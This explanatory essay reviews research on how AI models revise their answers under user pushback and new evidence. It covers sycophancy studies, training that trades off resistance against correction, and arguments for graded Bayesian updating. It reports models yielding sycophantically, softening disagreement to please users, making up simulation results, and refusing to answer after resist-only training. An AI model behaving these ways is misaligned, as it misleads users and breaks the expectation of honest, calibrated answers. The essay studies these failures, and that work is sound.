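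The models also kept choosing candidates close to ones they had already tested, even when their stated plan was to explore. They explored more widely when the researchers removed the past results from the prompt and made them available only through a statistical tool. Seeing the raw results seems to have influenced their choices too strongly, although the change didn't clearly improve their overall performance.

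### When the model can calculate what evidence is worth

Models do much better when they have the information to calculate how informative each piece of evidence is. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds containing eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They told models how probable each class was initially, which attributes its proteins tended to have, and which results each experiment tended to give for those attributes. In the simpler version, a model could combine these figures to calculate how probable a result was for each class, and therefore exactly how much to revise its probabilities.

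Without reasoning, the models violated the rule. The newer ones often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. By the end, all five models gave the true protein a probability more than 30 percentage points below the one given by a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning turned on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answers.

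In a harder version, no simple formula gave the answer, so the model needed to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly with reasoning alone. Models in this situation recognised that they needed a simulation but sometimes made up its results. When Filbry and colleagues let Gemini run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

Arithmetic is therefore no longer the main obstacle for a model that can reason and use tools. But a news story doesn't include the figures needed to calculate a likelihood ratio, so the model has to estimate the ratio itself. Murphy's experiment with explicit ratings suggests that models still have trouble with this.

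Filbry and colleagues also found that a model's forecasts can be inconsistent across conversations. They asked three models for probabilities of related events, such as a film's rating exceeding different thresholds. When they asked in separate chats, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. In a single chat, Gemini's answers did so in only 10% of scenarios. EvolveCast collected the forecasts before and after the news in separate prompts, so some of the apparent updates may be inconsistencies rather than responses to the news.

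### Smaller updates as an interaction goes on

In long interactions, models can respond correctly to evidence at first and then respond to it less and less. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, where three open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters played games against opponents with hidden strategies. They asked the models what they believed about the opponent, and also trained a simple statistical tool to recover the same information from the models' internal activity.

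If one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another plays it 40% of the time, each play of A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type, whether it comes in round 2 or round 15. A model whose response on the log-odds scale has halved by round 15 will multiply the odds by only 1.4 in that round.

Llama 3.1 70B showed this kind of decline, with internal estimates that moved by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later. The other models and games showed a similar decrease. By round 10 of the simplest game, the correlation between internal updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. The prompts were short, so the models weren't running out of space in their context windows. The opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover from a model's internal activity, which suggests that moves in the middle had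 less influence.

### What makes a model move too little or too much?

Whether a model underreacts or overreacts to evidence can depend on its size, at least on simple tasks. In the coin experiment by Samanta and colleagues, each model predicted the next flip of a coin with an unknown bias. A forecaster with no earlier view of the coin should put the chance of heads at 70% after seeing six heads in eight flips. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far toward 0% or 100%. This fits the weak responses of the small models in EvolveCast and the overreaction of the advanced models in the biochemical study.

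But size alone doesn't explain the results. Samanta and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the models' next-word predictions, so the models had no chance to reason. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning removed most of the error when the models could calculate how strong the evidence was. However, the models in the biochemical study overreacted even though they reasoned.

The strength of the evidence probably matters too. Akke and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models, like people, overreacted to weak signals in card-drawing tasks. A few noisy measurements are also weak evidence about which of thousands of candidates is best. People also tend to overreact when they consider more than two possibilities, and the biochemical problems had many, including 20 amino acids at each of several positions in a protein. We don't know whether models overreact for the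 same reason.

How researchers elicit a belief can also change the result. Gemma overreacted to opposing advice when it couldn't see its first answer, but stayed too confident when it could. EvolveCast hid the earlier forecast, used a ten-point scale and compared models with a crowd. The biochemical study inferred beliefs from written reasoning and compared them with a mathematical benchmark. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the same models weak and strong evidence on the same questions, and measure their beliefs in several ways.

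## Can a model yield less to pressure and still accept good evidence?

A model can learn to resist pressure and still accept good evidence, but usually only if its training rewards both. Models trained only to stand by their answers often become harder to correct.

Suppose every training example shows a model giving a correct answer, a user objecting, and the model keeping its answer. The model could learn to check whether an objection contains any evidence. It could also learn never to change its answer, which is simpler and fits the examples equally well. The difference would appear only later, when the model was wrong and a user gave it good evidence, such as a museum's notice saying that it closes on Mondays.

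### Do models defer to the user or to the claim?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that yielding to users is part of a broader tendency to revise answers to fit whatever the prompt contains. They tested four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions the models had already answered correctly. To each question they added a sentence endorsing a tempting wrong option, and they varied who endorsed it.

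Models adopted the wrong answer somewhat more often when the user endorsed it than when a friend or stranger did. But experts, textbooks and lookup tools had far more influence than the user. When the user and a source such as a professor backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly switched to the source's. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt listed its accuracy on earlier questions as 90% than when it listed 50% or 20%.

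Following a source that is right 90% of the time can be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. If a question has ten options and the source's mistakes are spread evenly, the source picks a given option 90% of the time when that option is right and about 1.1% of the time when another option is right. Its endorsement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 81. The models could not have known that the researchers had invented the endorsement. The experiment therefore shows that models take account of reliability, but not whether they give it the right weight.

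The researchers also told models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. The researchers checked that the models could use this information with a side task in which the best choice depended on whether the user received the reply. So expecting a reaction from the user doesn't seem to be the main reason the models yield. Training on human preferences could still have created the habit, which might persist even when no user is watching.

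### Less yielding, less correction

In another comparison by Shapira and colleagues, half of the questions were ones that a model had first answered wrongly, each paired with a suggestion of the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of these suggestions when they came from the user and 27% when they came from a credible source. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively.

Opus would score far better than Sonnet on a test that measured only sycophancy. But Opus also rejected nearly three-quarters of the suggestions from credible sources, although half of all the suggestions were correct. We can't tell from these averages which model used the suggestions better, because a model that adopted every suggestion and a model that adopted none would both end up with half of their answers right.

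Opus may also have been surer of its first answers. To rule out that explanation, the researchers compared each model with itself, before and after an attempt to make it less sycophantic. They used system prompts that warned against agreeing with the user and, in two small open models, steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. The attempts that most reduced adoption of the user's suggestions also tended to most reduce adoption of suggestions from credible sources. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 in the recent models and 0.90 in the open ones, even though the prompts mentioned only the user.

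The researchers then looked for a shared cause inside the two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each model, they identified 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, that supported sycophantic answers but seemed to matter little for ordinary ones, and set them to zero. When users disputed an answer, Llama then changed it 49% of the time, down from 85%, and Qwen 15%, down from 38%. Scores on most general tests barely changed.

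Both models also became less responsive to reliable sources. The table shows how far they moved, in log-odds, toward the answer that someone asserted.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.6 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.5 | 3.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| User asserts the correct answer | 5.9 | 3.0 | 19.1 | 13.3 |
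| Reliable source asserts the correct answer | 6.1 | 2.9 | 24.9 | 18.7 |

In Llama, removing the weights cut the response to a reliable source's correct answer by 53%, but the response to a user's wrong answer by only 35%. The result was better in Qwen, where the response to the correct answer fell by 25% and the response to the wrong answer fell by 42%.

A smaller response can be the better one, though. These questions had four or five options, so a source that is right 90% of the time justifies a move of about 3.3 to 3.6. Llama originally moved by more than 6, which multiplies the odds by over 400. After the change it moved by 2.9 to 3.9, which is about right. The main problem was that Llama moved almost as far for a user's unsupported opinion as for a reliable source, and removing the weights didn't fix this.

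When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, they found 39% of the same weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen. When they used a task that involved recalling facts, with no claims to respond to, they found about 1%.

### Measuring both on the same models

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured yielding and correction separately. When a model's first answer was right, the user proposed a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" The yielding rate is the share of right answers that the model gave up. When the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a short note supporting the right one. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that the model fixed. The researchers also presented the same note as the user's opinion, beginning "I think".

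These are the averages across four sets of questions, before any extra training:

| Model | Yielding rate | Correction rate, reference note | Correction rate, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3 gave in to pressure about a quarter as often as Llama 3.1 but corrected nearly as many mistakes when given a reference note. So a model can resist pressure without being nearly as resistant to evidence, although the comparison of Opus and Sonnet may suggest otherwise.

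Ma and colleagues next gave the models preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and teaches it to favor the better one. Some pairs rewarded keeping a right answer under pressure, and others rewarded correcting a wrong answer on evidence. On EX-FEVER, a set of claims to judge true or false, training Llama 3.1 only to resist pressure lowered its yielding rate by 32.9 percentage points. It also lowered the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers, by 53.7 points in response to reference notes and 48.9 points in response to the user's opinion. Training on both goals kept most of the reduction in yielding, at 26.4 points, and raised the two correction rates by 0.9 and 9.7 points.

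The true-or-false format may partly explain why that loss was so large. With only two possible answers, a model that switched after every message would have yielding and correction rates of 100%. Before training, Llama 3.1 had rates of 91% and 80% on such claims, so it may have been switching often without making much use of the notes. On PopQA, where the questions are open-ended and switching alone can't produce the right answer, the same resist-only training lowered yielding by 41.9 points and raised both correction rates by about 10. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because correction also fell sharply on maths problems with five options.

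Across the 16 combinations of model and question set, resist-only training reduced yielding in 12, but in 9 of those it also lowered at least one correction rate. Training on both goals gave mixed results in 7 of the 16, though some of the losses were trivial. In one case, Gemma's yielding fell by 15.4 points and one of its correction rates fell by half a point. Qwen3, which rarely yielded to begin with, was the hardest to improve, and resist-only training made it yield more on all four question sets.

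### Can the two behaviors be separated?

Ma and colleagues also found that yielding and correction involve many of the same neurons. For one set of questions, they listed the 50 neurons that contributed most to each. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 neurons were on both lists. Pressure and evidence also shifted the models' internal activity in similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.40 to 0.84 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

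Steering along one direction therefore tends to change both behaviors. The researchers tried to separate them by removing from each direction the part it shared with the other. After this change, 10 of 36 settings improved both correction rates without increasing yielding, up from 5. The best such setting for Llama 3.1 lowered yielding by 9.4 points and raised the correction rates by 4.5 and 1.5 points. With only 120 test questions, those changes amount to five, three and one answers, respectively.

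Some overlap between yielding to pressure and accepting good evidence is unavoidable, because both require a model to read a reply and replace its answer. This would be a serious obstacle only if the model had no other way to tell an empty objection from a useful one.

Room to reason may help a model yield less to pressure and still accept good evidence. In *Room to Reconsider*, steering stopped the small model Qwen3 4B from giving up any right answers after a bare objection, but it also cut the share of wrong answers the model fixed from 14% to 1.5%. The model had to answer without reasoning in that test. Shapira and colleagues likewise asked for only the letter of an option, so their results may exaggerate how closely giving up right answers is tied to fixing wrong ones.

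When Qwen3 4B could write up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) before its final answer, a bare objection led it to fix 43% of its wrong answers and abandon 14% of its right ones. With a limit of 96 tokens, it fixed 12% and abandoned 8%. An internal signal helped predict both kinds of change after short replies but not after long ones. The study didn't repeat the steering on this model with long replies, so we don't know whether it would then reduce yielding without also reducing corrections.

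Whether objections help overall also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If it fixes a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, objections raise its accuracy whenever its initial accuracy is below

c / (c + k)

For Qwen3 4B with long replies, this is 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.14), or about 76%. The model started at 66% and gained 5.7 points. If it changed its answers at the same rates on easier questions, where it started at 90%, it would lose about 8 points. Whether the same willingness to reconsider looks like a strength or a weakness can therefore depend on how hard the test is.

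### Training on good and bad arguments together

The clearest success comes from Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models argue about trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn, so that every conversation branched. They scored each reply by counting the correct answers in it and in the branches that followed. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, with equal numbers of examples where the model should resist and where it should give way.

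The test also contained equal numbers of good and bad arguments. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B ended with the right answer.

| Extra training | After a bad argument | After a good argument | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resist-only training made the model almost impossible to correct and didn't help it resist bad arguments, partly because in some training runs it ended up refusing to answer questions. Balanced training made the model better at both resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones. Before balanced training, asking "Are you sure?" cut the model's accuracy from 73% to 40%. Afterward, its accuracy stayed at 73%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B also improved on both, but Mistral 7B became much better at resisting bad arguments and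 slightly worse at accepting good ones.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96% of the trained 8B model's decisions to switch or stay from the probabilities it gave to the two competing answers. How confident the speakers sounded made no detectable difference. Relying on these probabilities is a good way to settle trivia questions, because the model has often partly learned the right answer in training. It might work less well when a user reports something the model couldn't have learned in training, such as a shop closing yesterday, because the model may give the true answer a low probability until it takes the user's evidence into account.

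*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires no retraining. It first asks the model to quote the user pressure and the relevant information in a prompt. While the model answers, the method reduces the model's attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information. With this method, Qwen3.5 9B followed a user's wrong claim 6% of the time instead of 24.5%, and followed the supplied information 60% of the time instead of 50.5%. In two-turn conversations, simply instructing models to distinguish unsupported claims from information also helped a lot, though less than the full method.

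These results show that a model can treat an opinion and a passage differently, but not that it can judge whether the passage is good evidence. The researchers chose or altered the passages to support false answers, and they counted following the passages as correct. The user's opinion also had some value, because when the method suppressed it completely, the model's accuracy in cases where the user was right fell from 97% to 93%.

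### What counting answers misses

Nearly all these tests score whether a model changes its answer, so they can't show why it has become harder to correct. Suppose a model is 95% sure of a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, and a user supplies a note that is 20 times as probable if the answer is wrong as if it is right. Its confidence should then fall to 49%, and it should switch answers. Suppose training against pressure raises the model's initial confidence to 99% but leaves its response to evidence unchanged. The same note then lowers its confidence to 83%, and it keeps its answer. The test records one fewer correction, although the model's confidence moved as far as before on the log-odds scale.

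In the first case, a developer would need to fix overconfidence; in the second, where training made the model move less, the problem would be a weak response to evidence. The log-odds results for Llama and Qwen show that removing weights weakened their responses. Ma et al. and Stengel-Eskin et al. report only their trained models' answers, not their confidence, so the cause there is uncertain. The Pander Score and the experiments that gave Gemma an invented adviser do measure confidence, but neither tested a way to train models to do better.

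### Teaching models to imitate a Bayesian

Another approach is to train models on the judgments of a program that follows Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this on flight recommendations. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user chose. It must infer from these choices whether the user cares about price, duration, stops or departure time. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B was right only 37% of the time, little better than chance. Training on the correct recommendations raised this to 61%, and training on the program's recommendations instead raised it to 76%. The program scored 81%.

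The program is often wrong, but it works better as a teacher than one that is always right because its guesses reflect only the evidence so far. After a single round, the right answer may depend on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed, so a model that copies right answers learns to make choices the evidence can't support. Training on the program's guesses also improved results on hotel recommendations and online shopping, so the models seem to have learned something that applies beyond choosing flights.

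*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the resulting confidence. The Gemma model that learned from the program matched the program's choices 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one that learned from correct answers. Its uncertainty also matched the program's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 instead of 0.30. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) includes a version of this training in which the model writes down its belief before acting, which would make changes in confidence easier to check.

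This doesn't show that such a model would handle an objection well. In training, the simulated users always revealed their true choices, so the models never had to learn to discount misleading ones. When Tsvilodub and colleagues made three of a user's choices random, the model agreed with the program less often.

*BASIL* applies Bayesian training to users' opinions. It prompts a model for its initial probability and for how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or false, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should conclude. If the model starts at 40% and rates the evidence three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, it should rise to 67%. If the user adds that she believes the claim, and the model's possible replies are 70% and 90%, the training favors 70%. The training reduced both sycophancy and departures from Bayes' rule, and it doesn't require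 knowing the right answer.

But the calculation relies on the model's own estimates, so a model could become perfectly consistent and still be wrong. The target also gives the user's opinion no weight, even when she has inside knowledge. The users in *BASIL* state their opinions before the model answers, so the training doesn't test how its confidence changes when someone disputes an answer it has already given.

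## Is graded revision better for an AI than a rule to hold or yield?

Graded revision is better whenever a model states its confidence or someone acts on that confidence. If the model only has to name an answer, holding often does just as well against a weak objection. Holding does better if the model badly misjudges how much weight objections deserve.

Suppose a model is 90% sure that a museum opens on Mondays, and a user who lives nearby replies that it doesn't. If local users dispute 60% of the model's wrong answers and 15% of its right ones, its confidence should fall to 69%, as the woman's did when her friend disputed the treaty date. The table shows the expected Brier score for each response (lower is better).

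| Response | Stated chance that the museum opens | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Graded | 69% | 0.43 |
| Hold | 90% | 0.51 |
| Yield | 10% | 1.13 |

No response could score better than 0.43 on average, because a model that is rightly 69% sure will still be wrong 31% of the time. Holding adds 0.09 to that minimum and yielding adds 0.70, so yielding is about eight times as bad a mistake.

The gap is smaller if we also count undisputed answers. Out of 1,000 answers, local users would dispute 195 and accept 805. A graded model that also raises its confidence to 95% when nobody objects would average 0.16 over all 1,000. A model that always stays at 90% would average 0.18, and one that drops to 10% after every objection would average 0.30.

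### Confidence, answers and actions

These scores apply when the model reports a probability. If it must answer yes or no to whether the museum opens on Mondays, the graded model and the holder both say yes, and both are right 69% of the time.

A fixed rule can give the same answers as graded updating if every objection is equally strong. If each has a likelihood ratio of 4, a graded model will change its answer to a yes-or-no question only if its confidence started below 80%, so a developer could tell the model to hold above 80% and yield below it. But the cutoff should be 55% for a bare "are you sure?" with a ratio of 1.2, and 99% for the museum's own notice, with a ratio of 100. A developer who sets a separate cutoff for each kind of objection has more or less rebuilt graded updating.

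The lower confidence matters when the user has to decide what to do. Suppose a wasted trip would take her an hour and phoning the museum first would take ten minutes. If the model is 90% sure, going without phoning wastes an average of 6 minutes, so the call isn't worth making. At 69%, it wastes an average of about 19 minutes, so she should call. The best answer is yes at both confidence levels, so only the graded model gives her a reason to call.

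Revising by degrees also matters when more evidence arrives. Say the user then finds a visitor's review complaining that the museum was closed on a Monday, which is also four times as probable if she is right. A model that had moved to 69% now goes to 36% and changes its answer, while a model that had stayed at 90% goes only to 69% and keeps it. Neither piece of evidence was strong enough to change the answer on its own, so a model that discards weak evidence as it arrives will miss their combined effect.

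In *Update Yourself Incrementally*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to treating every observation as something that either destroys a theory or leaves it untouched. One of his examples is a theory that a coin lands heads 95% of the time. Someone who believes this should expect a tail about once in twenty tosses, and should trust the theory a little less when one appears. If the alternative is a fair coin, a tail divides the odds on the theory by ten and each head multiplies them by 1.9. Nineteen heads and a tail therefore raise the odds almost 20,000-fold, even though the tail counted against the theory.

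### Why holding is hard to beat

The best argument for holding is that ignoring a weak objection adds almost nothing to the model's expected penalty. That penalty is twice the square of the change in confidence the model failed to make, so it shrinks quickly as the change gets smaller. An objection with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 should lower the model's confidence from 90% to 88%, and if the model stays at 90%, the expected penalty is less than 0.001. If a model ignored every objection that called for a change of less than 10 percentage points, the expected penalty would be at most 0.02 each time. When Alnasser and colleagues tested questions of fact, about 96% of first answers were correct, so a model that held its answers on questions like those would rarely be wrong.

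However, the Brier score barely penalizes slight overconfidence near certainty. An AI that stays at 99% when it should fall to 96% loses less than 0.002, even though the risk of error has nearly quadrupled, which someone checking a drug dose would want to know.

A graded model also has to judge how much an objection should change its estimate, and it may judge badly. But it can be wrong by a fair amount and still score better on average than a model that holds, as long as it moves in the right direction and by less than twice the correct number of percentage points. In the museum example, any figure between about 48% and 90% is better than holding.

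Gemma 3 12B went beyond that limit when it couldn't see its first answer. On average, it moved 2.58 times as far as it should have in response to opposing advice. An overreaction of that size would lower the museum forecast to 36% and give it an expected score of 0.64, which is worse than holding. Newer models may do better, but a developer should measure how much a model overreacts before asking it to revise its confidence by degrees.

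The first table understates the case for yielding, because the user is sometimes the authority. She knows what she meant by her question and which shops on her street have closed. If the objection comes from someone who works at the museum, and it has a likelihood ratio of 20, the model's confidence should fall to 31%. The expected scores for holding and yielding then almost swap, to 1.12 and 0.52, while the graded model again scores 0.43. Yielding is also usually right when the user gives an instruction, such as asking for a shorter answer, because the model has no probability to revise.

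### Settled facts and decisive counterexamples

The correct update on a settled fact is tiny, which addresses the concern that graded updating could make a model express doubt about things that are certain. If a model is 99.9% sure that Paris is the capital of France, even an objection as informative as the local user's should lower its confidence only to 99.6%, and most objections would be much less informative. The model should just repeat that the capital is Paris, because mentioning the change would make a trivial doubt sound serious. A capable model should be similarly sure that Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494.

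How much an objection to a proof should move a model depends on whether the proof has been checked. If the model has just written a long proof, an objection may be a good reason to reread it. But if a proof-checking program has verified every step, a user who says "I don't believe it" has given almost no evidence against the theorem. She might still reasonably ask whether the program checked the statement she cared about, which is a separate claim that the model may be less sure of.

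Other objections should change the model's mind at once. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. A model that had checked only those forty cases might be 95% sure that the formula always works. If a user says she has heard that it doesn't, the model should become somewhat less confident. If she tells it to try n = 40, it will get 1,681, which is 41 × 41, and its confidence should fall to practically zero.

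Yudkowsky allows for this case too. The theory about the coin can still be right after a tail, but a theory that makes exact predictions is in doubt as soon as one of them fails. Graded updating gives the right response in both cases.

### Users who keep pushing

Repeating an objection usually adds little evidence. If a model that revises by degrees counts each repetition as new evidence, a persistent user can easily change its answer, which is harder to do with a model that follows a rule to hold. The graded model therefore needs to keep track of what it has already counted.

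The model also has to allow for users who object to every answer. Suppose 20% of local users do this, perhaps to see whether the model will give in, and the other 80% are as discerning as before. Users will then dispute 68% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 2.1, so an objection should lower the model's confidence to 81% instead of 69%. As the share of users who dispute everything grows, the graded response gets closer to holding the original answer.

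Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its choice of reply works more like a policy than a single decision. Anthropic recommends this exercise mainly for requests that could be harmful, but it would also help with objections. The model would estimate how many of the 1,000 users would have objected if its answer had been right.

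Users can also forge evidence. Suppose half of users would paste in a notice of Monday closing if the museum closed on Mondays, and only 0.5% would if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 100, so the model's confidence that the museum is open on Mondays should fall from 90% to 8%. If forgers raise the 0.5% to 5%, the ratio drops to 10 and the model's confidence should fall only to 47%, at which point it should check the museum's website before answering. Always holding would prevent forged notices from misleading the model, but would also make it ignore genuine ones.

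### When the model's confidence is wrong

Graded updating starts from the model's own confidence, so it works badly if that confidence is unreliable. Suppose a model says it is 60% sure on questions like the museum's but is right 90% of the time. After the local user's objection, its confidence would fall to 27% and it would change its answer. The correct figure is 69%, so it should have kept the answer. Its expected score would be 0.78, worse than the 0.44 it would get by staying at 60%.

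Holding doesn't help an overconfident model. If its stated confidence is 90% but it is right only 60% of the time, the objection should lower its confidence to 27%. Graded updating lowers it only to 69%, and holding leaves it at 90%, which is worse.

Botas and colleagues point out that the probability a model reports depends on how researchers ask for it. That probability may also differ from the confidence the model conveys in ordinary replies. A model might say 70% when asked for a number and then write "the museum is definitely open" in its next answer. Developers therefore need to compare both the numbers and the wording with how often the answers are right. Until the numbers are reliable, a model would do better to explain what made it less sure and suggest a way to check.

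### Polite words and real doubt

A more serious risk is that a model can use graded wording to please people while seeming reasonable. Botas and colleagues describe an employee who has met the clients and is nearly certain that a deal will fall through, although the boss is convinced it will close. The employee tells the boss that it might not work out but there is still hope. This answer moves toward the boss's view without any new evidence, even though it doesn't endorse that view.

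Models often soften disagreement in a similar way. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models with false statements based on exam questions. Sometimes the user asked directly whether the statement was true, and sometimes a student or professor mentioned it while asking for reading suggestions. Models generally pushed back less when asked for reading. Across the five languages tested, they pushed back in 65% of replies to these requests. In 29% of replies, they mixed disagreement with praise or confirmation, usually putting the agreeable part first.

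The researchers then tested what 300 English, German and Chinese speakers took away from such replies. Each person read five and rated the accuracy of the false statements on a five-point scale before and after. Depending on their group, they saw:

- a plain refutation
- indirect pushback, such as calling a claim "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"
- affirmation followed by indirect pushback
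- affirmation alone

Among English and German speakers, only plain refutation reliably moved the ratings in the right direction. In each language, 29% of ratings called the false statement inaccurate after indirect pushback. After plain refutation, 47% did in English and 44% in German. Even clear disagreement often failed, perhaps because it was easy to overlook. Replies to requests for reading material averaged 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained the pushback.

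Chinese speakers responded differently, and only affirmation followed by indirect pushback significantly corrected their beliefs. Each combination of language and reply type averaged 25 people, which is too few to base a theory on. The Chinese participants also reported more education than the others.

The experiment shows that indirect wording can fail to convey that a claim is false. It doesn't show what probability people would infer from "I'm less sure now", because the readers weren't objecting to an answer and the statements weren't in real doubt. Politeness also makes such phrases hard to interpret. In a 2006 paper cited in *Pushback in a Haystack*, the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert linked how people interpret probability phrases to their expectations of politeness. A user may take "I may be mistaken" as good manners and miss a real loss of confidence,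 or take it literally and see doubt where the model has none.

Even careful readers can disagree about how much confidence a reply conveys. Botas and colleagues had two AI judges estimate that confidence as a probability, and their estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points for about one reply in nine. Together, the judges predicted the consensus of human raters better, on average, than another human rater did. So a developer can't assume that a given user will read a hedge the way most people would.

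A graded reply should therefore begin with the answer, then say plainly whether the model's confidence has changed and why. "I still think it's open, but I'm now about 70% sure" is much harder to misread than "there may be some nuance here". A developer can also check whether the doubt is real by giving the model the same evidence from a third party, much as *BASIL* did. If the model expresses doubt only when the user objects, the doubt is probably there to please the user.

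### What a simple rule still does better

A simple rule makes a model more predictable. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution,' Just in Case Chatbot Has a Consciousness* reports that Anthropic moved from specific rules to broad principles because specific rules, though they make a chatbot's behavior more reliable, also limit it. A user who knows that "are you sure?" will never change an answer knows how much weight to give an unchanged one, while a graded model's reply depends on estimates the user can't see. But a rule to hold unless the user offers new evidence also requires judgment about what counts as evidence. Only an absolute rule avoids that judgment, and it would prevent anyone from correcting the model.

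The simple rule's clearest advantage is that it is easier to test. If a model gives up an answer after an objection that offers no evidence or argument, a researcher can tell from that one conversation that it broke a rule to hold. Testing graded confidence takes many more conversations. A researcher would need about 500 answers stated with 69% confidence to check that about 69% of them are right, give or take 4 percentage points. A single bad outcome proves nothing, because the model should be judged on the evidence it had at the time, as *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* argues. Revisions expressed in words are even harder to grade, since Alnasser and colleagues found that human coders agreed better on whether a model had kept its claim than on how far it had revised it.

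Ease of testing may influence what developers choose to measure. In March 2026, OpenAI staff introduced tests of how well the company's models follow its published rules (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). A pass-or-fail test is much easier to write for "don't reverse a correct answer under pressure" than for "lose the right amount of confidence". If developers mostly reward what is easy to test, their models may hold their answers too often.

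A model trained to follow a rule to hold also resists pressure well, and developers can keep most of that benefit without applying the rule everywhere. They can train a model never to change a well-supported answer because of repetition, insults or annoyance alone. A model that updates by degrees should also keep its answer in those cases.

Blunter ways of making a model firmer can go wrong. *Pushback in a Haystack* had models begin their replies with "Wait a minute", which generally led them to contradict more false statements and use less sycophantic wording. But some of the extra pushback was against true statements.

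### What the forecasting tournament can support

Forecasters' small revisions in the tournament were mainly a sign of good first estimates. Training a model to copy those revisions wouldn't improve its first answers, so the tournament doesn't show that models should revise in small steps when users object.

The finding about frequent updating is a little more useful because it suggests that a model following an unfolding event should reconsider its forecast when news arrives.

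The argument for graded updating comes from the scoring rule and Bayes' rule, which apply to objections as well as news. But neither these rules nor the tournament's records show whether users' objections carry information. To find out, a developer could record how often real users dispute right and wrong answers on different subjects, then test whether a model that uses those rates scores better on new conversations than one that holds its answer.

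### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both ask for honesty about uncertainty. OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

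In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage from the new Spec that criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person really wants. Mowshowitz takes OpenAI's position to be that the model should warn people when they are making a mistake and then let them make it. The museum model could do this by explaining why it still expects the museum to be open, and then helping the user plan a different day if she wants one.

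An earlier version of the Spec, from February 2025, ranked its rule against flattery above its advice to express uncertainty. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Don't be sycophantic" as a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" as a guideline. Users can override a user-level rule by saying so explicitly, while context alone can override a guideline. The advice to express uncertainty was therefore easier to override, although a good reply to an objection needs to avoid flattery and admit doubt.

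Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar in philosophy to the old one, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An objection that should lower confidence from 90% to 69% is one such case, because the user has given real evidence but not enough to change the answer.

In its constitution, Anthropic describes calibration in more detail. It wants Claude to be an AI that "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". A model whose confidence had fallen to 69% would break this standard if it still claimed 90%, or if it told the user she was right. Anthropic also counts "deliberately vague or non-committal answers" as a breach of honesty when Claude gives them to avoid controversy or placate people. It asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", which rules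 out the employee's reply to the boss.

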